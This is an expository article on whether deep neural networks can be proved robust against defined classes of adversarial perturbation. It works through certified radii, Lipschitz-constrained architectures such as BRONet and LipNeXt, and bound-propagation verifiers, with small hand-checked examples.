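# Can deep neural networks be proved robust against known classes of attack, and does that show they are not black boxes?

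## What it means to fool a network, and three meanings of "black box"

A deep neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple fixed function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights, sometimes millions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers use such networks in image and speech recognition, medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

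Critics make two complaints about deep neural networks. One is that small, deliberate changes to the input can produce wrong answers, and nobody can guarantee that they won't. The other is that nobody can say why a network gives the answers it does. People use the phrase "black box" for both. Certified robustness is the branch of research that tries to prove that no change of a stated kind alters a network's answer. It addresses the first complaint, but its bearing on the second is much less clear.

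### How a small change alters the answer

Most of this research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. An image classifier takes a photograph as a list of brightness values, computes a score for each class, and answers with the highest-scoring class. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. If "panda" gets 7.1 and the runner-up, "gibbon", gets 4.6, the margin is 2.5. The answer stays "panda" as long as "panda" scores higher than every other class.

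Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that very small changes can close the gap. They took an image, picked a wrong class, and ran an optimisation program that looked for the smallest change that would produce the wrong answer. They succeeded for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. In one series, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the altered photographs "ostrich", though each looked to a human viewer like its original. The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels that an ordinary image file can hold for each colour. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed on purpose so that the network gives a wrong answer, though the right answer has not changed.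 (If the attacker repaints the panda until it really is a picture of a gibbon, the network has made no mistake.)

Random changes are far less effective than changes chosen by search. On images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes chosen by search were about one-sixteenth that size and reduced accuracy to zero.

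A simple classifier shows where the difference comes from. Suppose there are two classes, and the margin on an image of 3,072 values is a weighted sum of those values, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. Suppose the margin is 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights can move each value by 8/255, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that the margin falls. Each move lowers the margin by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96, which flips the answer. Moves of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically shift the margin by about 0.02.

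In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that people had often seen adversarial examples as a flaw of deep networks in particular, even though linear classifiers, which use a simple weighted sum of their inputs, have the same problem. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters back to 2004 in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

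### Attack classes, attack algorithms and budgets

An attack class is the full set of changes an attacker is allowed to make, however the attacker finds them. An attack algorithm is one procedure for searching that set. Projected gradient descent, a standard algorithm, starts at a random point in the set and takes a small step in the direction that raises the network's error fastest. If the step leaves the set, the algorithm returns to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats the process from there, perhaps a thousand times. Many other algorithms search the same set.

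Robustness against a known class of attack therefore means robustness against every change in a defined set. "Known" describes the set, not the attack algorithms. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that no attacker takes part in the proof. A proof about the whole set thus also covers algorithms that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover changes outside the set, however obvious they are.

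Researchers usually define the set by a budget, ε, which is the largest change the class allows. They measure the size of a change with a norm, and two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single input value. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A robustness figure means little without both the attacker's budget and the norm used to measure it. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 levels at once. An ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker who changes more values must change each by less. In a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 lets the attacker change one colour value of one pixel by 36 levels, 1,296 values by one level each, or all 3,072 by about 0.65 of a level. Neither of these two attack classes contains the other, because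 the single change of 36 levels exceeds the ℓ∞ limit, and changing every value by 8 levels takes about twelve times the ℓ2 budget.

### What a certificate asserts

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, for a budget ε, if no change to x of size at most ε alters its answer. Formally, F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A certificate is a proof that F is locally robust at a given input.

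In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) frame the task as a minimisation. For each rival class, they subtract the rival's score from the right class's score and look for the smallest difference that any attack in the attack class can produce. If that minimum is above zero for every rival, no attack in the class can change the network's answer. A verifier, a program that tries to produce certificates, only has to prove that the minimum is above zero, not find its exact value.

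The certified radius is the largest budget for which a method has proved a given answer stable. For the weighted sum above, an ℓ∞ budget of ε can lower the margin by at most 3,072 × 0.01 × ε, or 30.72ε. A margin of 0.5 therefore stays positive under any budget below 0.5/30.72, a little over 4 levels out of 255. Deep networks have no such short formula, and most of the technical work in the field goes into finding substitutes.

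A verifier is sound if it never certifies an answer that a permitted change could alter. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that never certifies anything is sound. Many verifiers are sound but incomplete. When one fails to certify an answer, a permitted change may be able to alter that answer, or the method may be too imprecise to prove that none can. Some methods rely on random sampling and are sound only with a stated probability, such as 99.9%.

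Two percentages summarise how robust a network is on a test set. Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, and attack algorithms then find adversarial examples for 300 of the 900. The empirical robust accuracy, the share of all test images still classified correctly after the attacks, is 60%. Suppose a verifier certifies 450 of the correct answers. The certified accuracy, the share both correct and certified at the stated budget, is 45%. The true share of robust, correct answers lies between the two. A better attack can only lower the 60%, and a better verifier can only raise the 45%. Li and colleagues describe attacks as overestimating the true share and verification as underestimating it.

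All of these definitions concern a network's answer on a particular input. No useful network can be unfoolable on every input. If one image is gradually blended into another that gets a different answer, the answer changes somewhere along the way, and at that point an arbitrarily small change is enough to alter it. Only a classifier that always gives the same answer has no such points. A network that labels every image "cat" can be certified on every input at any budget, however often it is wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correct answers, which gives this network 10% on a test with ten equally common classes, one of them "cat".

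The blending argument is less damaging than it may seem, because most blends of a cat and a lorry are pictures that nobody will ever submit. Mangal and colleagues note that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on all realistic inputs if inputs from different classes lie at least 2ε apart. New inputs are a more practical worry. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, a 2024 experience report, observes that a robustness requirement usually applies to specific images, which leaves no real guarantee for unseen data. There are two partial remedies. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates how the network will do on further inputs from the same source, and a fast enough verifier can check each new input as it arrives, so that the system rejects uncertified answers or refers them to a person.

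A certificate also does not establish that the answer is right, since a network can give the same wrong answer on every nearby input. In the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) explains why the field settled for stability. To prove that a classifier recognises dogs, one would first have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Robustness requires no such definition, because it only compares the network's answer on one input with its answers on nearby ones.

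### Why researchers wanted proofs

Empirical robust accuracy is easier to obtain than certified accuracy, and for some years it was the only evidence for most defences against adversarial examples. Those defences have a poor record.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that one leading conference had accepted that year. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the defences did well because a side effect hampered the usual attack algorithms. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke six of these completely and one partially, using only the class of attack that each defence's designers had specified. They left out two other defences from the same conference because those came with proofs.

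Defences kept failing even after testing improved. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with results against attacks designed specifically to defeat them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from three leading conferences, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of a baseline model. No single strategy would have worked against all of them, so a standard automated test would not have caught the failures. They claimed only that the evidence for the defences was worthless, not that the ideas behind them were. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a position paper from 2025, reports that later attacks bypassed over 50 published defences.

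Athalye and colleagues pointed out that one successful attack is enough to break a defence, whereas the defender has to show that no attack can succeed, which testing never does. Still, some defences without proofs have held up. Adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples with their correct labels, was one of the nine defences from 2018, and it kept 47% accuracy on a standard set of small images at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. NIST lists it and two families of methods that give proofs as the most promising defences. But the 47% is an upper limit on accuracy under attack, and testing alone gives no lower limit.

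### Three meanings of "black box"

In computer security, "black box" describes how much somebody can see of a system. NIST defines a black-box attack as one by an attacker who may be able to submit inputs and read outputs but knows little or nothing else about the system. In this sense, a network is query-only for its customers but not for its owner. Secrecy gives limited protection, since recent techniques can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. A secret system also isn't necessarily complex. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophy paper, describes a proprietary program that courts use to estimate the likelihood of reoffending. The documentation indicates that the program is not too complicated to understand.

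A network can also be opaque, meaning that people can inspect its insides but cannot say why it gives its answers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin describes this sort of black box as a function "too complicated for any human to comprehend", and counts deep networks as examples.

Two toy networks in Bollig's notes show that size is not the only source of the difficulty. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first has weights of 1, −1 and 0 and computes the larger of its two inputs, which a patient reader can confirm on paper. The second has the same structure but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049 and (4, 9) into 9.026, so it seems to do roughly the same job, but this is not evident from its weights.

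In the third sense, a black-box network is unguaranteed, meaning that nobody can prove anything about how it will behave. In their paper on *Reluplex*, an early verifier, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) called the difficulty of giving formal guarantees a major obstacle to using deep networks where safety depends on them. Writers easily mix this sense with opacity. Bollig, for example, calls networks black-box models with a rather opaque structure, then immediately asks whether anyone can give formal guarantees for them.

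The second toy network shows that these are different complaints. Its three ReLU units never produce a negative number, the weights that combine them (0.24, 0.84 and 0.97) are all positive, and the last step adds 0.07. The output is therefore at least 0.07 for all of the infinitely many possible inputs, and we can prove this without knowing what the network is for.

Whether proofs of robustness show that networks are not black boxes is thus two questions, one about guarantees and one about explanation. Both go back to the abstract in which Szegedy and colleagues announced adversarial examples, which also described what networks learn as "uninterpretable."

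Mangal and colleagues hold that certification ends the cycle of attacks and defences within the attack class it covers. Cullen and colleagues, in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025), deny that this amounts to security. Rudin wants models that people can understand wherever the stakes are high. Some philosophers answer that one can establish that a system is reliable without understanding how it works. If they are right, a proof might be worth having even if the network stays opaque.

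## The view that a proof can rule out every attack of a class

By 2023 researchers had written thousands of papers on adversarial examples, but Mangal and colleagues were unsure how much this work had changed practice. Developers still deployed networks that attackers could fool, and few had adopted certified defences. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the research was still worthwhile.

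Their main argument is that a certificate, unlike a test, covers every attack within the budget. Mangal and colleagues call robustness within a budget a minimal requirement for using a network where security is at stake, but they don't claim that norm budgets describe every attack that matters. Whether meeting that requirement makes a network secure is a separate dispute.

A certificate covers one input and those near it, but anyone deploying a network wants to know how it will perform in general. Mangal and colleagues complain that the literature often leaves this unclear, partly because "certified defence" can refer to training a network, evaluating it or using it.

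### Certification in training, evaluation and use

Certified training uses the verifier's results when adjusting the weights, so that the network's answers are easy to certify. The verifier is also used at two other stages, to measure certified accuracy on a test set and to check new inputs as they arrive.

Mangal and colleagues think certification is useful mainly when it starts in training, because verifying a network only afterwards is slow. They cite results from 2021 in which leading verifiers, applied to a small image classifier after training, needed as much as five minutes per input to finish on up to 80% of the inputs. That is too slow for a self-driving car that has to decide whether to trust its reading of a road sign. Faster verifiers are usually less precise, and on an ordinary network they may certify almost nothing. But a training procedure that includes a fast verifier can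 steer the network towards functions on which that verifier works well.

A system in use receives an input x′ that somebody may already have altered, and it never sees the original x. Suppose the verifier certifies the answer on x′ at budget ε. If the attacker's change was no larger than ε, x lies within ε of x′, so the certificate covers x too and the network would have given it the same answer. If the verifier fails to certify x′, we cannot tell whether the answers match. An attacker can exploit this by submitting inputs that the verifier cannot certify, so that the system declines to answer.

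### A lower limit on accuracy under attack

Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem for evaluating a network's overall accuracy under attack. Inputs come from some source, such as photographs from a particular kind of camera. The attacker may know every weight in the network and may use any rule, even a random one, that changes each input by at most ε. By the theorem, the network's accuracy on the attacked inputs is at least its certified accuracy on the original ones.

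Let F(x) be the network's answer for an input x, and F\*(x) the true label. The attacker adds a change δ to x. The network is right on the attacked input if F(x + δ) = F\*(x + δ).

1. Assume that no change within the budget alters the true label. Then F\*(x + δ) = F\*(x), and it is enough to show that F(x + δ) = F\*(x).
2. Suppose x is one of the inputs that certified accuracy counts. The verifier has proved that F(x + δ) = F(x), and the answer on x is correct, so F(x) = F\*(x). The network is therefore right on the attacked input.
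3. On all other inputs, assume the worst, which is that the attacker always succeeds. The network is then right on exactly the inputs that certified accuracy counts. Real attackers can only do as well as this or worse.

In the example from the previous section, a verifier certified 450 correct answers out of 1,000. The theorem, however, is about the source of the inputs, and the 1,000 images are only a sample from it. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far the certified share in a sample is likely to differ from the share for the whole source. With 99% confidence, the share for the whole source is no more than 4.8 percentage points below the measured 45%. So we can expect at least 40% accuracy against any attacker within the budget, provided that the test images are a fair sample of the inputs the network will receive. With 10,000 test images, the margin of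 error shrinks to 1.5 points.

Mangal and colleagues assume that inputs with different true labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that no change of size ε or less alters an input's true label. The proof uses only the second assumption directly, but the second requires the first. If a cat picture and a dog picture were less than 2ε apart, the picture halfway between them would be within ε of both, so it would have to be both a cat and a dog.

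Mangal and colleagues consider the separation well supported by evidence, and note that people want robust classifiers because the true labelling is stable. Both assumptions seem safe for everyday photographs and small budgets, since changing each pixel by a level or two doesn't change what the photograph shows. They could fail elsewhere, for example on a grey-scale scan where the only sign of a disease is a spot of nine pixels, each 20 levels brighter than its surroundings. Erasing the spot is an ℓ2 change of 60/255. A network with a certificate at 72/255 on this scan must give the same answer with and without the spot, so one of the two answers is wrong. Setting the budget therefore requires knowing how small a meaningful difference can be.

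### The simplest certificate

The theorem applies to certificates from any sound verifier. The simplest kind needs only two numbers, the margin and the Lipschitz constant.

Let S(x) be the network's list of scores for an input x. The scores have ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L if ‖S(x′) − S(x)‖ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖ for all inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm. If L is 1, an attacker who changes the input by 0.1 in this norm can change the scores by at most 0.1.

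To flip the answer, the attacker has to close the gap between the winning score and some rival. Let a be the amount by which the winning score falls and b the amount by which the rival's score rises. Both changes come out of the same allowance, because a² + b² can be at most (Lε)². Under that limit, the sum a + b is largest when a and b are equal, at Lε/√2 each. The gap therefore shrinks by at most √2·Lε. The runner-up starts closest to the winner, so if it can't catch up, no other class can. The answer is safe as long as √2·Lε is less than the margin, which gives

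certified radius = margin / (√2·L).

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.3, the radius is 0.212. This covers an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 (0.141) but not 72/255 (0.282), which would need a margin of 0.4.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this relation between margins and Lipschitz constants to certify networks that were too large or too complicated for earlier methods. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking*, emphasise that once the Lipschitz constant L is known, certifying an answer takes only the single run of the network that produces it.

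The formula also helps when an input has already been altered. A change of size ε lowers the margin by at most √2·Lε, so it lowers the certified radius by at most ε. If the original image has a certified radius of at least 2ε, every version the attacker can produce still has a radius of at least ε, and the system will answer rather than decline. For a budget of 0.141, this requires a radius of 0.282, which is more than the example image's 0.212. The attacker can't change the network's answer for that image, but might reduce the radius to 0.071 and make the system decline to answer.

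### Why ordinary networks fail the test

Almost every ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant, but we don't learn its value by training the network. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard, so every known method can take impractically long on large networks. An upper limit is easier to get, by multiplying the constants of the layers together. If one layer at most doubles the difference between two inputs and the next at most doubles it again, the two together at most quadruple it. For a layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights, the constant is the most that the table can stretch any input. ReLU never increases the difference between two inputs, so it doesn't raise the limit.

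The product of the layers' constants is usually a poor limit on the network's own constant. Three layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of 8, and the margin of 0.3 then yields a radius of only 0.027. Twenty such layers would give a product of over a million. The product can be too high because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

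A tighter calculation would not be enough, because the true Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks are large. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same small photograph. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet has a margin of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the right direction reduces it to zero. By the formula above, its true Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. The other classifier is designed to have a constant of 1, so its margin of 0.34 gives a certified radius of about 0.24. Although its margin is thirty times smaller, its answer provably stays the same at more than three times the distance at which the ResNet's answer changes.

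Rescaling doesn't help either. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 divides both its constant and every margin by 100, so the certified radius doesn't change. The network needs large margins relative to its constant, which requires a different design and different training.

Mangal and colleagues are optimistic about this, because a suitable function always exists if the classes are far enough apart. For two classes, A and B, one such function is the distance from x to the nearest realistic input of class B minus the distance from x to the nearest realistic input of class A, all divided by two. Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. On a realistic input of class A, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2ε. The function is therefore at least ε there, and no change smaller than ε can make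 it negative. This function shows that the goal is possible, but nobody has a list of all realistic inputs from which to compute it, so engineers still have to find a network that approximates it.

### Layers that preserve distance

The usual approach is to fix the constant before training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product is at most 1, however many layers there are. One way to achieve this is to divide each table of weights by the most it can stretch an input. But the scaled table shrinks differences in most other directions, and these losses compound from layer to layer. If each of twenty layers keeps 90% of a difference, only 12% is left at the end, so the certificates remain valid but the margins are tiny.

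Orthogonal matrices are tables of weights that rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any distances, so they avoid the loss. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that leaves every input unchanged. An orthogonal layer has a constant of exactly 1.

Ordinary training doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, since each weight update moves it slightly off. One early method, Parseval networks, added a penalty to the training objective for departures from WᵀW = I. As Brau and colleagues explain, the penalty only brings the weights close to orthogonal, so the constant is no longer exactly 1. Later methods train an unconstrained matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one with a formula that works for any entries.

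Two of these formulas start from a skew-symmetric matrix A, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter applied to image networks in 2021, is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

In the two-by-two case, A contains one free number. If its rows are (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), the formula gives a W with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). This W turns the input (5, 0) into (3, −4), which has the same length. Any other number would also give a rotation, by a different angle, so training can adjust the number freely without breaking the guarantee.

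The other formula is the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. Swapping the rows and columns of A turns it into −A, so it turns exp(A) into its inverse, exp(−A), as orthogonality requires. Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolutions, also from 2021, use this series. A program can add only finitely many terms, so the result may have a constant slightly above 1. The network also has to compute the series again for every input.

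Orthogonality is harder to guarantee in image networks because many of their layers are convolutions, which apply one small grid of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image. Making the kernel orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. The Cayley method solves this with the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves. The convolution then becomes a separate matrix multiplication for each wave frequency, and the program can make each of these matrices preserve distance before transforming the result back. The method is exact, but every layer has to compute two transforms.

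Researchers have since proposed many other constructions, and *Orthogonium* (2026) presents a software library of them.

### BRONet: reflections and a loss that spreads the margin

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, looked for a formula that is both exact and cheap. They chose

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

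where V is a tall, thin matrix of free numbers. The formula describes a mirror. The columns of V pick out some directions in the input space, and W reverses the part of the input that lies in those directions and leaves the rest alone. If V has the single column (1, 2), W turns (1, 2) into (−1, −2) and turns (5, 0) into (3, −4). Distances stay the same, as they do in any mirror.

The formula needs no series, and the only matrix to invert, VᵀV, is small because V is thin. V also has to be thin because the columns of a square V would normally cover every direction, and W would then only reverse the sign of every input.

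Exact orthogonality matters because the certificate assumes a constant of 1. Lai and colleagues found that another construction, which approximates a matrix square root step by step, could lose its orthogonality when training started from a common choice of initial weights. Their own formula produces only reflections, so a single layer cannot represent other orthogonal matrices, such as a rotation by 30 degrees. In their experiments, though, networks with many such layers did about as well as networks built from more general ones.

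A constant of 1 doesn't produce large margins by itself. A network with tiny margins on every image would give valid but useless certificates. The usual training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a network for giving the right class a high probability, but does little to widen the margin once the answer is right. A common fix is to subtract a fixed amount from the right class's score during training, so that the right class has to outscore the others by more than that amount.

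Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every image a large margin, because the constraint limits how complicated a function it can represent. They therefore want training to concentrate on images whose margins are still small. Their "logit annealing" loss does this by multiplying the usual cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right class after the subtraction. With β = 2, an image with p = 0.95 counts about 1,350 times less than one with p = 0.5, compared with about 14 times less under cross-entropy alone. On a test with 100 classes, the median certified radius rose from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.284 with logit annealing.

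### LipNeXt: staying on the orthogonal manifold

BRONet and its predecessors all convert unconstrained numbers into orthogonal matrices, which adds a lot of computation when training large networks. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the conversion by starting with orthogonal weights and changing the training step so that they stay orthogonal. Fredrikson and Kai Hu also co-wrote the 2023 paper with Mangal.

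The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. For two-by-two rotations, the surface is a circle with one point for each angle. An ordinary training step moves in a straight line and so leaves the circle. LipNeXt's training procedure removes the part of the step that points away from the surface. It then turns the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ and multiplies the current weights X by exp(Δ). Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, X·exp(Δ) is orthogonal too. On the circle, the multiplication adds a small angle to the current one.

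Computing the exponential would normally take the most computation, but training steps in large networks are small, so a few terms of the series are enough. When the size of Δ is below 0.05, the program uses only I + Δ + Δ²/2, and the first term it drops is no larger than about 0.00002. Larger steps get one or two more terms, and very large ones get the full exponential. The small errors would build up over thousands of steps, so after each pass through the training data the program replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

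Hu and colleagues also avoid convolutions. They show that when the kernel is small compared with the image, and the image wraps round at its edges, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. (A channel is one of the grids of numbers that make up an image inside the network.) For example, if the input is a row of numbers x₁, x₂, … and the kernel has two weights, a and b, each output is axᵢ + bxᵢ₋₁. The sum of the squared outputs includes 2ab times the sum of the products of neighbouring numbers. That sum of products can be positive or negative depending on the input, so the convolution preserves length for all inputs only if a or b is zero.

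A kernel whose only nonzero entry is 1 shifts the image, so LipNeXt uses shifts. In each block of the network, one-sixteenth of the channels move one pixel up, equal shares move down, left and right, and the other three-quarters stay in place. Numbers that leave one edge come back at the opposite edge, so the operation only rearranges them. An orthogonal matrix mixes the channels before the shift and its inverse undoes the mixing afterwards, so different blocks can shift different combinations of features. Inside the blocks, information moves between pixels only through the shifts. Without them, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs fell from 85% to 62%.

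Rotations, reflections and shifts are all linear, and any stack of them collapses into a single orthogonal matrix, so the network needs something non-linear between them. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it turns both −3 and −5 into 0, which erases the difference between them. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. The absolute value turns both 3 and −3 into 3, but it keeps the difference between −3 and −5, and it never increases a difference. Previous networks often used an activation that sorts numbers in pairs, and the absolute value can also do this when combined with rotations. For example, rotating the pair (2, 5) by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of the first number and rotating back gives (5, 2).

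At the end, the network reduces each channel to the square root of its sum of squares, which again cannot increase a difference. The whole network therefore has a constant of at most 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Hu and colleagues trained versions with up to two billion weights, while the largest BRONet in their comparison had 86 million. Certified accuracy on a large set of photographs was still rising with network size.

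### Conditions on the guarantee

The derivation of the certified radius assumes exact real-number arithmetic, but computers round. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the standard program for a Lipschitz method that three of Mangal's co-authors published in 2021. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits as robust at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, but attacks within that budget succeeded on more digits than the program had left uncertified.

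One common source of error is the procedure for estimating how far a layer can stretch its input. It approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops early gets too small a constant and too large a radius. Orthogonal layers make this estimate unnecessary, but rounding can still affect them. If rounding left each of 32 layers with a constant of 1.01 instead of 1, the limit for the whole network would be 1.37, and the radius of 0.212 would really be 0.154. Brau and colleagues raise this concern about LipNeXt, which trains with low-precision numbers to save time.

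The method also excludes some of the most widely used networks. Transformers, the networks behind language models, rely on attention layers, which multiply quantities that both depend on the input. Such products have no Lipschitz constant over all inputs because, like x², they get steeper without limit as the inputs grow. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention whose slope is limited, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

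## Proving robustness by calculating bounds through a trained network

A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly a network's output can change across all possible inputs, so certificates that rely on it usually need a network built to keep the constant small. Other verifiers use the weights of an already trained network to calculate how far the margin can fall near one input. They work on many more kinds of network but can take far longer.

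All of these methods compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole attack class, and certify the network's answer if that bound is above zero. A network with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods find such bounds and why the faster ones sometimes fail.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network chooses between two classes, and its margin is

m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 1.5.

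It has two neurons, units that each apply ReLU to a weighted sum. At the input (1, 0) both sums are 1, so the margin m is 1 − 1 + 1.5 = 1.5. The attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, so x₁ can range from 0.3 to 1.7 and x₂ from −0.7 to 0.7. A certificate must show that m stays above zero for all of these inputs.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants doesn't achieve this. Moving both inputs by 0.7 can change a sum by 1.4, so the first layer can double a change. The last step can double it again, because one ReLU's output can fall while the other's rises. The margin could fall by up to 4 × 0.7 = 2.8, so this method guarantees only m ≥ −1.3.

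### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation works out a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, starting from the inputs.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at least 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and at most 1.7 + 0.7 = 2.4.
2. The difference x₁ − x₂ is also at least 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and at most 1.7 + 0.7 = 2.4.
3. After ReLU, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2.4.
4. The margin is lowest when the first neuron gives its smallest output and the second its largest, so m ≥ 0 − 2.4 + 1.5 = −0.9.

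A bound below zero neither proves nor disproves robustness, and this one is lower than it needs to be. The second neuron reaches 2.4 only at the input (1.7, −0.7), where x₁ + x₂ is 1, so the first neuron gives 1 rather than 0. No single input produces both extremes, but the interval calculation combines them because it doesn't track which inputs lead to which values.

In a larger network, the program repeats the same steps layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. But each layer adds to the overestimate in the ranges it receives, so for deep networks trained in the ordinary way, the final ranges are usually too wide to be useful.

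### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation tracks how each value depends on the inputs. It replaces every ReLU with a straight line above or below it, so the bound on the margin becomes a weighted sum of the inputs. Several current verifiers are based on CROWN, a linear relaxation method published in 2018.

Suppose the sum t that enters a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Within that range, ReLU(t) never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

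ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

It also never falls below the line αt, for any slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN uses a slope of 1 if u is further from zero than l, and a slope of 0 otherwise. In the example l is −0.4 and u is 2.4 for both neurons, so the slope is 1.

1. The first neuron adds to the margin, so the program needs a line below it: ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≥ x₁ + x₂.
2. The second neuron lowers the margin, so the program needs a line above it: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 2.4(x₁ − x₂ + 0.4)/2.8, which is about 0.857(x₁ − x₂) + 0.343.
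3. Putting both into the formula for the margin gives m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.857(x₁ − x₂) − 0.343 + 1.5, or m ≥ 0.143x₁ + 1.857x₂ + 1.157.
4. Both weights are positive, so the worst input is (0.3, −0.7), and m ≥ 0.043 − 1.3 + 1.157 = −0.1.

This bound is much closer to zero but is still not a proof. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for better slopes. If the slope in the first step is 0.857 instead of 1, x₁ cancels out and the bound becomes 1.714x₂ + 1.157, which is at least −0.043. No other slope does better, so lines of this kind cannot provide a proof.

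In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the last layer. It replaces that layer's ReLUs with lines, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. Li and colleagues estimate that for a network with l layers of w neurons, the amount of computation grows with lw³, compared with lw² for intervals. With 1,000 neurons per layer, CROWN's linear bounds might therefore take hundreds of times longer to calculate than intervals.

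### Splitting into cases

The upper line for the second neuron is too high by 0.343 where x₁ − x₂ is zero. A verifier can remove this error by treating positive and negative values of x₁ − x₂ separately.

1. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, the second neuron's output is exactly x₁ − x₂. With the same lower line for the first neuron as before, m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 1.5 = 2x₂ + 1.5. Since x₂ is at least −0.7, m ≥ 0.1.
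2. If x₁ − x₂ is zero or less, the second neuron's output is 0, and m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5, which is at least 1.5.

Every permitted input falls under one of the two cases, so m ≥ 0.1 and no permitted input changes the network's answer. The bound is exact, because the margin at (1, −0.7) is 0.3 − 1.7 + 1.5 = 0.1.

The proof needed only one split because the verifier split on the right neuron. If it had split on the sign of x₁ + x₂ instead, the bound for the positive half would still have been −0.043, and the verifier would have had to split again. Verifiers therefore use rules of thumb to choose which neuron to split next.

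### Complete verifiers and the aircraft networks

Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. Splitting can make a verifier complete. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, the network is linear in each remaining case, and standard methods can find its exact minimum.

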